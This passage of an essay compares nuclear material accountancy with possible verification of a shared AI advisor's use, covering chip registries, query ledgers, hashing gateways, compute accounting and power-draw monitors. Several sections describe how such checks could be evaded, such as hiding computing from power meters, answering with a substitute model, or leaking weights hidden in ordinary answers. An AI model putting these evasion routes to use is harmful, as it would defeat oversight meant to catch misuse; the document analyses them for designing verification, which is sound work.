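The mandate is less clear for weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as testing the conventional explosives that compress a bomb's core. Comprehensive agreements cover nuclear material, and the equipment lists in the Additional Protocol include nothing specific to building a weapon. A state could therefore argue that its explosives tests are outside the IAEA's mandate. The counterargument is that such tests would be a good reason to ask whether the state also has undeclared plutonium or uranium. That justifies questions, and perhaps a request to visit, but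 it does not make the tests themselves a diversion of material. In South Africa, inspectors examined the weapons programme in detail, with help from nuclear weapon experts, because the government had asked them to.

### Is this a judgment of purpose?

The IAEA's method depends on what a state can do and how it behaves towards inspectors, and is not designed to judge its motives. If a coup replaced a cautious government with an aggressive one, an intelligence service would presumably revise its view of the country immediately. The IAEA's analysis of possible routes to a bomb would stay the same, because the country would still have the same reactors, spent fuel and engineers. None of the six factors would have to change either, until the new government began sending late reports or turning inspectors away.

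Looking for undeclared material requires judgment. Anyone who has a plant's figures and their errors can calculate the same material unaccounted for (MUF) and the same chance of missing a loss, but there is no such calculation for the chance of missing a plant that may not exist. Two competent analysts could look at the same purchase of vacuum pumps, the same metallurgy paper and the same new building in a satellite image, and disagree about whether they are signs of undeclared nuclear work. To draw a conclusion, the IAEA must have found no indication that "in its judgement" would be a safeguards concern.

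Inspectors also have to judge purpose on a smaller scale. In the Kalahari, they had to work out what a deep shaft under a vehicle workshop was for. This is easier than working out what a government plans to do with its uranium, because a shaft's depth and shape suit some uses better than others, and inspectors can compare them with the official explanation. But they still have to decide whether that explanation is believable. Assessing the cooperation factor takes similar judgment. Dates are enough to establish that a report was late, but a government's responsiveness to a question depends partly on whether its answers satisfied the people who asked.

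The IAEA gave up some equality of treatment for a better chance of detecting a hidden nuclear programme like Iraq's. This seems reasonable, since the older inspections in Iraq followed the rules and missed almost everything that mattered. The IAEA also kept its conclusions about declared and undeclared material separate. A government that thinks the agency has been unfair about undeclared material can still accept its figures for declared material, which do not depend on the broader evaluation.

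Information from other governments is harder to reconcile with equal treatment of states. The IAEA can check a tip by taking its own samples, as it did in Iran, but governments with good satellites and spies can still influence which buildings inspectors ask to see. Those governments are likely to watch their enemies much more closely than their friends, and the IAEA's uniform procedures can only partly correct for that bias.

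## Which properties make nuclear material countable, and which of them AI shares

Inspectors can account for plutonium without asking what its owner wants, because diverting some leaves less material than the records show. The owners of a shared AI advisor would have to find something they could measure that shows a similar shortfall when somebody misuses the advisor.

### What accountancy depends on

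Accountancy works for nuclear material because the material has six properties, at least approximately:

- Every nuclear weapon requires it. If a state could build a bomb from something else, a perfect account of its uranium and plutonium would reassure nobody.
- Only a few kinds of plant can produce it in a usable form, and they are slow, large and fairly hard to hide. Otherwise a state could replace whatever it had taken before the inspectors came back.
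- It does not appear or disappear without a known cause. When 10 kg leaves a store, the store has 10 kg less and some other place has 10 kg more, so a shortage is a reason to look elsewhere.
- Nobody can copy it. A thief who wants 8 kg of plutonium has to take 8 kg, and can't leave the original behind.
- Instruments can identify it. An inspector with a radiation detector doesn't have to trust the label on a can.
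- Roughly known amounts matter. Inspectors can treat a shortage of 5 grams differently from one of 9 kg.

Most of these properties have exceptions. Plutonium decays, though predictably, and Iraq hid large plants for years. Still, a diversion always leaves a shortage, because the material is conserved and nobody can copy it. The other properties affect whether inspectors notice the shortage and how much it matters.

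### Five things the owners could count

A shared advisor would run on AI chips, specialised processors that data centres use by the thousand. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, would store what it had learned. Engineers measure the computation used to train a model or answer a question in chip-hours or in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The owners could also count queries or measure the length of the answers.

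| | Necessary for what the owners fear | Few, slow and visible sources | Conserved | Impossible to copy | Identifiable with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, though better software needs fewer | Yes | Yes | Yes, without an advanced factory | Mostly, by serial number and inspection |
| Computing work | Yes | Partly, since large data centres are visible but small jobs are not | No, though the number of chips sets a ceiling | Partly, since anyone can copy the results | Partly |
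| The advisor's weights | Yes, for using this advisor | Yes for training, no for copying | No | No | Yes for an exact copy, less so for an altered one |
| Number of queries | Only for a new answer | No | No | No, since one answer can serve many people | Only through a log |
| Length of answers | Only for a new answer | No | No | No | Only through a log |

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because they are physical objects. If 1,000 of them leave a data centre, they are still somewhere, and nobody can copy them. Advanced chips also come from few factories, with fewer than two dozen producing the sub-14-nanometre class in 2023 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Uranium sources and nuclear plants are more spread out (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), so chip production is arguably easier to monitor than uranium production.

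Computing work is harder to account for because nobody can store it, so there is no stock of past chip-hours to measure again. But the number of chips limits the work they can do. Ten thousand chips can supply at most 240,000 chip-hours in a day. Inspectors could ask the operator to account for those hours, and perhaps check the explanation with the power sensors described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

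The weights are valuable and hard to produce, but a thief can copy them and leave the originals untouched, so an inspector who later checked the originals would find nothing missing. The files for the largest models can run to terabytes, which Ansari notes may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy, but an ordinary one no longer matches if someone changes even a single weight.

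Queries and answers are the least countable, because copying them leaves the originals in place. Suppose an agriculture ministry holds 1,000 of the advisor's answers and an official copies 200 of them for the army. If the official had taken 200 of 1,000 cans of uranium, an inspector would find only 800 left. With the answers, the inspector would still find all 1,000. The inspector could use a log to confirm that the ministry had received 1,000 answers, but not to learn how many copies exist or who has read them. The army's own count would still be zero, because it never had to query the advisor.

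An inspector can weigh the same container of uranium again next year but can't remeasure a past query, which is over in seconds and leaves only a log entry. If someone has altered the log, there may be no independent quantity to compare it with.

### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry would list each advanced AI chip under a unique identifier and record where it went from manufacture to destruction. Ansari describes this as analogous to nuclear material accountancy. Baker worked out how inspectors could check such accounts, mostly with methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials.

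In this scheme, states would report the location, specifications and identifier of every advanced AI chip, and of the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre chips only at declared factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. At a data centre, inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. They would check that each one was there and that nobody had tampered with it.

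Baker proposes requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum time between receiving it and shipping it, so that an operator with something to hide could not claim that a requested chip had left the day before. At the factories, instruments on the machines could monitor output, while inspectors looked for undeclared purchases of materials and checked what left the site. Inspectors could also watch old chips being destroyed, so that nobody could report chips as melted and then use them elsewhere.

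The IAEA's rule for sample sizes would work for chips too. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, inspectors who ask to see 300 chosen at random have a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. But it is less clear than with plutonium how many missing chips should worry anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of 17 chips out of 100,000, just over that limit, inspectors would have to check about 16,200.

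A registry also needs an opening inventory, and manufacturers have already sold many chips that were never inventoried. Scher and colleagues would look for these chips through supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. The IAEA had a similar problem when it checked the first declarations of North Korea and South Africa, and it got a clear answer only in South Africa, which cooperated.

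Undeclared sites would also be a problem. Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. States that pursued weapons in secret usually built undeclared plants. A secret data centre might be harder to confirm than a secret enrichment plant, because computing leaves no equivalent of the uranium particles that inspectors collect on cloths. A large data centre would use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites might detect, but so would many other data centres. Radiation detectors at borders also wouldn't find smuggled chips, because chips are not radioactive.

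Ansari thinks a registry would take engineering work but no fundamental research. Meters inside the chips, which could count their operations, are further off. Ansari estimates that the most important treaty mechanisms of this kind would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the meters in every new chip. Ansari estimates that the opportunity could close around 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

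### The dispute over an IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal for such an agency is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's leaders. They expected the world to eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could deploy their systems. The three leaders thought tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make this workable.

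An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) develops the comparison in more detail, matching chips and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants. Both technologies require large investments, can yield safe or harmful products, and have a numerical measure of quality, such as operations per watt for computing or the level of enrichment for uranium. But the measures differ in how closely they track danger. Uranium enriched to 90% is closer to use in a bomb than uranium enriched to 4%, while a chip that does more operations per watt is also better for harmless work such as weather forecasting.

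Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, along with a non-proliferation agreement for the most advanced chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would combine a global registry with limits built into the chips, so that nobody could train a model above a set size. They chose computing power because developers need it before a dangerous model exists and because regulators can measure it objectively. They accept that any fixed limit would soon become outdated, since better methods achieve the same capability with less computing. A skilled bomb designer can also use less plutonium, but only within fairly narrow physical limits.

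Some of the objections have little to do with counting. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. Stewart thought nobody had yet shown a credible path from AI to the destruction of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would have signed a treaty in 2023. But governments can change their minds, and inspectors' ability to find chips doesn't depend on how dangerous governments think AI is.

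Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, concluded that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI because it is "essentially software-based" and, unlike nuclear weapons, does not depend on special materials with measurable signatures. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* also reports the argument that AI is too intangible to safeguard like nuclear material. This is right about weights and answers, but hardware deserves more attention. Afina and Lewis themselves mention that training can require supercomputers, which are tangible enough to inspect.

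Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology and AI both depend on finite physical inputs. But they object that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help design a medicine or a nerve agent. They also say reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, which is too strong, because France reprocesses fuel for civilian power and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

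Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, also disputes that these lines were ever so clear. According to *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where the line was, and the thresholds came out of political, legal and technical negotiation. The dispute over uranium just under 20% fits this well. Even so, Klyman and Piliero identify a real difference between nuclear technology and AI. A country can run ordinary power reactors for decades without 90% uranium, but it is hard to name a comparable ability that a general-purpose AI advisor could lack without becoming much less useful to civilians.

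Klyman and Piliero add that private companies lead AI development. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. This would complicate an inspectorate's work, but IAEA inspectors already face the same difficulty at many privately owned nuclear plants.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave three reasons against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The first is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Limits on AI would therefore burden hospitals and banks as well as armies, but this wider range of uses does not make chips harder to count.

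They also argue that AI has no input that governments can keep from others as they can plutonium. Chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary, and point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Belfield, quoted by Ansari, says that most assessments consider such diversion "relatively small and insignificant". Either way, smuggling is better evidence against export controls than against accountancy, because there was no global registry against which to check for missing chips.

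Their remaining reason is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This matters for accountancy because the IAEA could base its significant quantities on one explosive device, and AI has no obvious equivalent threshold. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create such a threshold by giving its inventor a lasting advantage. The shared advisor is assumed to be superhuman, so it might cross that threshold. But all of its owners would already have it, and they couldn't use the threshold to decide how many answers are too many.

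Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on international standards and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines. These bodies can set rules for particular uses of AI without trying to keep the technology from anyone. Such rules could make a medical system safer, but rivals who suspected each other of seeking military help from AI would still need a way to check.

Supporters of hardware controls name several of the same weaknesses. Ansari notes the lack of radiation and the ease of copying weights, and adds that the IAEA depends on the consent of states and took decades to build. An article in Lawfare warns that plans for an AI agency must account for the trouble nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in countries such as Iran and Syria. A good chip registry would not help much if a government kept inspectors out of the data centre.

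### Building an AI and asking it questions

Much of this debate is about who may build a powerful AI. It makes sense to look at hardware to answer that question, because training such a model takes many advanced chips, usually in large data centres. Limiting what people ask an existing AI is a question about use, but the two questions are easy to confuse because training and answering run on the same chips.

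The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Monitoring would start by establishing whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which is called inference. Finding only inference would often be good news for an inspector, because the treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI applications. The same finding would not help the owners of a shared advisor separate civilian questions from military ones, because answering either kind is inference.

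OpenAI wanted its proposed agency to leave some decisions about use to individual countries, including what an AI should be allowed to say. That is reasonable if the danger comes from building the system, but it does not help rivals who share one advisor, since each could set the rules for its own questions.

Nuclear accountancy can largely avoid this problem because a state that wants to make a bomb from stored plutonium has to open the store and remove the plutonium. A state can misuse chips without moving them. Suppose the advisor runs on 50,000 chips in a sealed building, and one owner spends a week asking how to sink a rival's submarines. At the next inventory, all 50,000 chips are in their racks with their seals intact, so the count matches the books, as it would if the owner had asked about malaria.

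Operators could also keep a registry of what the chips do. In the simplest version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they would record each job's size, its model and project, and whether it was training or inference. The work describes this as a weak guarantee, because an operator could probably falsify the entries or split one large job into several small ones. Even if accurate, these entries would not show what anyone had asked. Ansari found almost no research on governing inference through hardware.

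Counting chips could still help the owners with a related fear, that one of them might copy the weights and run a private advisor hidden from the others. The copy would need chips, and a registry might show that some were missing or that an undeclared site had bought them. This gives less protection if the advisor needs few chips. If a copy could run on 16 H100s, its owner could keep it outside monitored sites without exceeding the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

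## Whether use of a shared advisor could be counted and checked

If the owners of a shared advisor kept a log of queries, they would need to know that the entries were true and that no query was missing. IAEA inspectors check a state's declaration for the same two things, correctness and completeness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, starts from that distinction and works out how states could check one another's use of AI chips.

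### A ledger of queries

The owners would first put every copy of the advisor's weights, and the chips that run it, in a single guarded site. Inspectors from each owner would watch the doors and seal the racks. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They consider it difficult to monitor the use of a model, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy. They think one promising approach is to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and watch that data centre closely.

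Every query and answer would also have to pass through one monitored channel. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that could monitor such a channel. It computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves the site. A hash is a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for testing.

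The operator and the inspectors don't have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check what the other side's equipment sent.

The ledger would record which state asked each query, when, how much computing the answer took, and the hash of the query and answer. Each state would sign its queries with a secret digital key, so it could not later deny them and nobody else could ask in its name. Each entry would also include the hash of the previous entry, so if someone deleted or changed an old entry, the later hashes would no longer match the copies that the other owners had kept. A short question would need a secret random number added before hashing, or a rival could hash a list of likely questions and look for a match.

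Inspectors could then check a random sample of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, whatever the total number of records. In a ledger of 98.5 million queries, 0.1% would be 98,500 false records. If only 1,000 were false, inspectors would need about 295,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is too many to do by hand, but computers could do most of them.

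Cankaya and colleagues had not built the gateway when they published the design, though they expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that data has no other way to leave the building. The gateway monitors only the boundary, so if someone inside asked the advisor a question and memorised the answer, there would be no hash to check.

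### Whether the answer came from the advisor

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the gateway saw it, but not that the advisor wrote the answer. An operator could free up computing power by secretly answering some queries with a smaller model, and the ledger would still look complete.

Asking the same question again and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because answers often differ even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, set to always choose the most likely next word, gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, which can change the word the model chooses.

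Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by controlling the deliberate randomness. A language model normally picks each token, a word or part of a word, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the checker uses the operator's seed, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly, and the rest usually have only two or three alternatives. In tests, they needed only 300 tokens of output to identify almost perfectly a model compressed to save computing. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the operator and the checker used different types of chip.

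A shared advisor would be an easier case than most, because the owners could set aside some of the site's own chips for re-running queries. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why a re-run might not match the original, and think operators could deal with all of them fairly simply, such as by recording every seed or doing the arithmetic in whole numbers.

Much of the newer work is for customers of commercial models, whose owners want to keep the weights secret. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which a company publishes a hash of its model, records about a kilobyte of data per token while answering, and must then prove that randomly chosen answers are genuine. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer reruns parts of the computation inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, and compares the results with the company's records.

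A zero-knowledge proof would go further by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing what went into it. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), such proofs still take minutes per query for large language models, and the older systems that Karvonen and colleagues discuss would need about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor while the weights and any hidden instructions stay secret.

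So inspectors could probably verify that logged answers are genuine, at least for a sample. They would have to examine the chips to find unlogged queries.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a set of AI chips account for all the work the chips did. Baker and colleagues chose chips because high-end ones have few uses besides AI and take up a lot of space. Data and algorithms are easy to hide, and electricity has too many other uses.

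They describe three ways to do the sum. In the first, inspectors use electricity meters and cameras to count the hours for which chips were active. They then work out how many of those hours the declared work would have needed:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak speed achieved)

The last term causes most of the difficulty. Chips rarely run at their peak speed, and the share they achieve varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the equipment. Suppose a site's chips were active for 1,000,000 chip-hours, and the declared work would have taken 300,000 at peak speed. If inspectors assume that the chips ran at 30% of peak, the declared work accounts for every hour. But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 33%, the work would have needed only about 909,000 chip-hours, leaving about 91,000 for other work. Inspectors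 can guard against this by assuming the highest plausible efficiency, but then an honest operator with slower software will have hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient.

The second method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. It suits an advisor better than it suits training a new model, because training often repeats operations to save memory, while answering questions normally doesn't. The third method compares power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. All three methods depend on re-running a random sample of the declared work to confirm that it was real.

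Baker and colleagues write that there is "no simple way" to work out a chip's rate of computation, even with sensors attached. Nobody can yet reliably predict the efficiency and power pattern of a given job, or detect code and data designed to fool a re-run. Engineers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and build small computing clusters that both sides trust. Until there is substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks.

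### The advisor's balance

With those problems set aside, the owners could write a balance much like the one for a nuclear plant:

Unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − declared chip-hours

Chip-hours cannot be stored, so an account of them would have no opening or closing inventory. The declared total would include idle time, maintenance and logged queries.

Suppose the advisor runs on 10,000 chips for 100 hours, or 1,000,000 chip-hours, with no idle time. Each query takes 0.01 chip-hours, or 36 seconds on one chip. The ledger lists 98.5 million queries, which account for 985,000 chip-hours. The remaining 15,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of the total, are unexplained. Restarts after crashes or unusually long queries may have used them, but they would also be enough for 1.5 million unlogged queries.

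A shortage of 1.5% would be just too small to trigger an alarm at a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1%, or 80 kg, at such a plant, and the shortage would be 120 kg, or 15 significant quantities. If the advisor's balance were as accurate as that plant's, the smallest misuse that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 33,000 chip-hours, or 3.3 million queries.

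Current methods are probably less accurate than that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could deliberately hide from a power meter. They measured one type of Nvidia chip and expressed the result as a share of the work the chip could do at full speed.

| What the inspectors have | Most hidden work they could not rule out |
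|---|---|
| A power meter, and a check on the type of arithmetic declared | 116% |
| The same, plus re-runs of the declared work at a known chip speed | 34% |
| The same, plus assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's idle power | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. The high figures aren't purely theoretical, since Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 41% of a chip's capacity in an experiment. The lower figures depend on knowing how fast the operator's chips ran, and no method for observing that is ready for use. Without such a method, re-running the declared work helps very little.

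Even the best figure, 5.9%, would be 59,000 chip-hours at the invented site, enough for 5.9 million queries. The 1.5% in the example is therefore optimistic. But these figures are worst cases, which assume that the declared work leaves the chips with spare capacity. If logged queries kept every chip at full speed, there would be no room for anything else, whatever the meter showed. The owners could make cheating harder by building a site just large enough for their needs.

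The comparison with plutonium also makes the chips look slightly worse than they should. The 1% figure for a reprocessing plant describes accidental errors, which a dishonest operator could make worse, whereas Kimpson and colleagues calculated what a deliberate cheat could get away with. But the IAEA's figure is based on decades of operating experience, while theirs comes from single chips in a laboratory, and they give no estimate for a whole data centre.

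Cloud companies could do a simpler version of this sum today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that a company estimate each customer's computing from the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed achieved and the time they were active. The company would add up the customer's jobs and compare them with the chip-hours on the bill. This could reveal careless records. It is weaker against a dishonest company, because the company writes both the job records and the bills. The comparison is also partly circular if the company has to estimate the computing from the billed hours.

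### A rule against unlogged use

Under a counterpart to the "purposes unknown" rule for missing plutonium, the owners could treat any use outside the ledger as a violation, whatever the question was. A state would break the rule by secretly asking about malaria just as much as by secretly asking about submarines. Inspectors would never have to find out what was asked or argue about its purpose.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that works this way. Kimpson clamped a sensor to one chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip did only permitted work, either answering queries with a small language model or sitting idle. The monitor then raised an alarm whenever the current stopped looking like those recordings. It was given no examples of forbidden work, but it detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a day-long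 test, typically within three seconds. It also raised an alarm for undeclared but ordinary scientific computing. An alarm therefore means only that the work is undeclared, and Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

The result is impressive but less useful for a shared advisor than it seems, because Kimpson looked for training hidden among declared answers. An unlogged query would use the same model and chips as the logged ones, so its current would presumably look the same. The monitor might catch an owner training a new system at the site, but inspectors would still need the balance to detect extra questions.

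False alarms could also be a problem. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson has since reported one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, although the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 114,000 false alarms in 100 hours. The monitor could also miss hidden training if the original recordings were incomplete or contaminated, so inspectors would have to test it regularly with work they knew to be undeclared.

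Unexplained chip-hours should therefore be a reason to ask questions, as MUF is, and only a confirmed unlogged query should count as a violation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious area more intensively, then demand wider access, and in an extreme case have the chips switched off during the investigation. Switching off a shared advisor's chips would punish every owner for something that perhaps only one of them had done.

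When plutonium is missing from a Japanese plant, Japan has to explain it, but if 15,000 chip-hours were unexplained at a shared site, it might not be clear which state had used them. The owners could get around this by dividing the chips among themselves and closing a separate balance for each state, much as the IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas. With five owners, each would have 200,000 chip-hours. If four of them each had 750 unexplained and the fifth had 12,000, or 6% of its share, the others would know which state to ask. Some capacity would be wasted, because one state's chips might stand idle while another state was waiting for answers.

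### Copies and rival systems

Iraq's declared uranium was accounted for while its scientists enriched other uranium in secret. Likewise, an owner's accounts at the shared site could balance while the owner asked its military questions elsewhere, using a stolen copy of the weights or a rival system of its own.

The gateway should make it harder to steal a copy of the model, since the weights would have to leave through a monitored channel. But Cankaya and colleagues warn that information can be hidden in ordinary-looking answers. They estimate that, in the worst case, a one-terabyte model could leak this way from a site with 200,000 chips in less than three days. They call this the largest remaining weakness in the design, and think it could be much smaller if inspectors could reproduce every answer exactly.

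An owner could train a smaller model to imitate the answers it had properly logged, and so might not need the weights.

The owners would have to look everywhere else for rival systems, and the ledger would be of little help. If one state's queries suddenly fell by half, it might have found another source of advice, or it might equally have cut its research budget. The owners would need something like the chip tracking in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues add interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology. These measures could work well against a project with hundreds of staff, but probably less well against a stolen copy, which might need only a handful of loyal people to run it.

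### Secret questions

A government's questions may be as sensitive as the answers. If a health ministry asks how to contain an outbreak it has not announced, or a finance ministry asks what would happen if a large bank failed, rivals could learn a lot from the wording. States would be reluctant to use a shared advisor if its other owners could read their questions.

The owners could therefore seal the contents and let inspectors see only the hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to protect the stored text. Each state could keep its own queries, encrypted and on its own territory, and produce one only when inspectors asked for it. It could delete them after a few days if nothing seemed wrong. Or inspectors could choose hashes at random, without seeing the text, and the state would have to keep only the matching queries. But a state could not use deleted queries to answer a later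 accusation. Storage would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of producing an answer.

Even a sealed ledger would reveal some information through its totals. If a state made 400,000 queries in one night after months of light use, a neighbour's defence ministry would want to know why. The owners could limit this disclosure by letting only the inspectorate see each state's totals, much as the IAEA keeps inspection data confidential, but they would then have to trust the inspectorate's conclusions.

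Inspectors could check most of the ledger without reading it. A computer in a sealed room could re-run a query, compare the answer with the record and report only a pass or a fail. This would work for checking that the advisor produced the answer, but not nearly as well for checking that the query was civilian, because someone would have to write a program to judge the query's purpose, and the owners had hoped to avoid such judgments. If the program flagged a query as doubtful, a person would probably have to read it. Baker and colleagues would have the suspected state's own employees read it first and let inspectors read it only as a later step.

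The IAEA also has to protect secrets, but an inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without knowing how the plant made it. An inspector could tell whether a state had asked about malaria or submarines only from the text of its query, which is the part that must be kept secret.

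## Whether any amount of answers could serve as a significant quantity

The owners of a shared advisor would not have to read one another's questions if they knew how many answers were too many. Nuclear inspectors can treat 9 kg of missing plutonium as serious without asking what anyone wants it for, because 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. The owners would need a similar threshold for answers, below which a state could do little harm, whatever it had asked. They could measure answers by number, length, the computing work behind them or the information they contain.

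### Number, length and computing work

Queries are easy to count, but a state limited to 1,000 queries can get around the limit by putting ten questions into each one. The number of queries is also a poor measure of danger, since a ministry could ask a million questions about crop diseases without worrying anyone, while a single answer about a flaw in a rival's radar might decide a battle.

If one answer can be enough, the significant quantity is one query. If the invented site's balance were as accurate as a reprocessing plant's, it could reliably detect unlogged queries only when there were at least about 3.3 million of them. That threshold would be 3.3 million significant quantities, compared with 33 at the plant.

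Length is no better a measure, as two recent results in mathematics show. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that one of its models had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when certain polynomial maps can be reversed. The post was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning. In November, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. That proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré's (2026) *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. A length limit low enough to stop the first result would also stop the advisor from writing a paragraph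 about malaria.

The amount of computing an answer takes doesn't measure how useful the answer is, although it looks more promising as a unit because hard questions tend to take more of it. A team of AI agents at Anthropic produced about six billion tokens to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check, although mathematicians had proved the theorem long before. If the advisor has already solved a problem for one state, it can repeat the answer to another with almost no computing. Better software also reduces the computing needed for the same answer from year to year.

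### What bits measure

A more fundamental measure is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose someone has hidden a document in one of 1,048,576 numbered boxes. An asker who learns whether it is in the first half can rule out 524,288 boxes. The next answer rules out half of the rest, and after 20 answers only one box is left. In general, n yes-or-no answers can single out one of 2^n options.

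Bits measure how many options an answer excludes, which has no fixed relation to what the choice is worth. Twenty bits might identify one resident of a large city or the one alloy in a million that will survive in a centrifuge. The number of bits needed also depends on what the asker already knows. A state whose engineers have narrowed the alloys down to 16 needs only four more yes-or-no answers, and the advisor's other owners can't easily find out how far the engineers have got.

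Information theory does offer one guarantee that does not depend on what the asker wants. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, studied how much an eavesdropper could learn from clues such as the timing of someone's keystrokes. They proved that a leak of n bits multiplies the chance of guessing any secret correctly by at most 2^n:

Chance with the answers ≤ chance without them × 2^n

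Twenty yes-or-no answers from the advisor can improve an asker's chances of guessing correctly by a factor of at most about a million, because an asker who tossed a coin for each answer instead would match all 20 about once in a million attempts. The limit also holds if some correct guesses are worth more than others. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends it to any way of scoring the asker's gains, as long as no score is negative.

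This is close to what the owners need, but the formula also includes the asker's chance of guessing the secret without the answers, which Issa and colleagues describe as "completely outside the control of the system designer". The same allowance of bits can therefore be harmless for one secret and decisive for another. If the secret is a random 128-bit key, an asker who learns 20 bits still has one chance in 2^108 of guessing it. If the secret is which of 1,000 designs will work, ten bits can be enough to identify it.

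The limit is also too high to be useful for messages of ordinary length. At eight bits per character, a message of 216 characters contains up to 1,728 bits, and 2^1,728 is a number with 521 digits. To get a useful guarantee, the owners would have to restrict the advisor to a few dozen yes-or-no answers. Even then, one of the questions could be whether a rival's most important cipher has a practical weakness.

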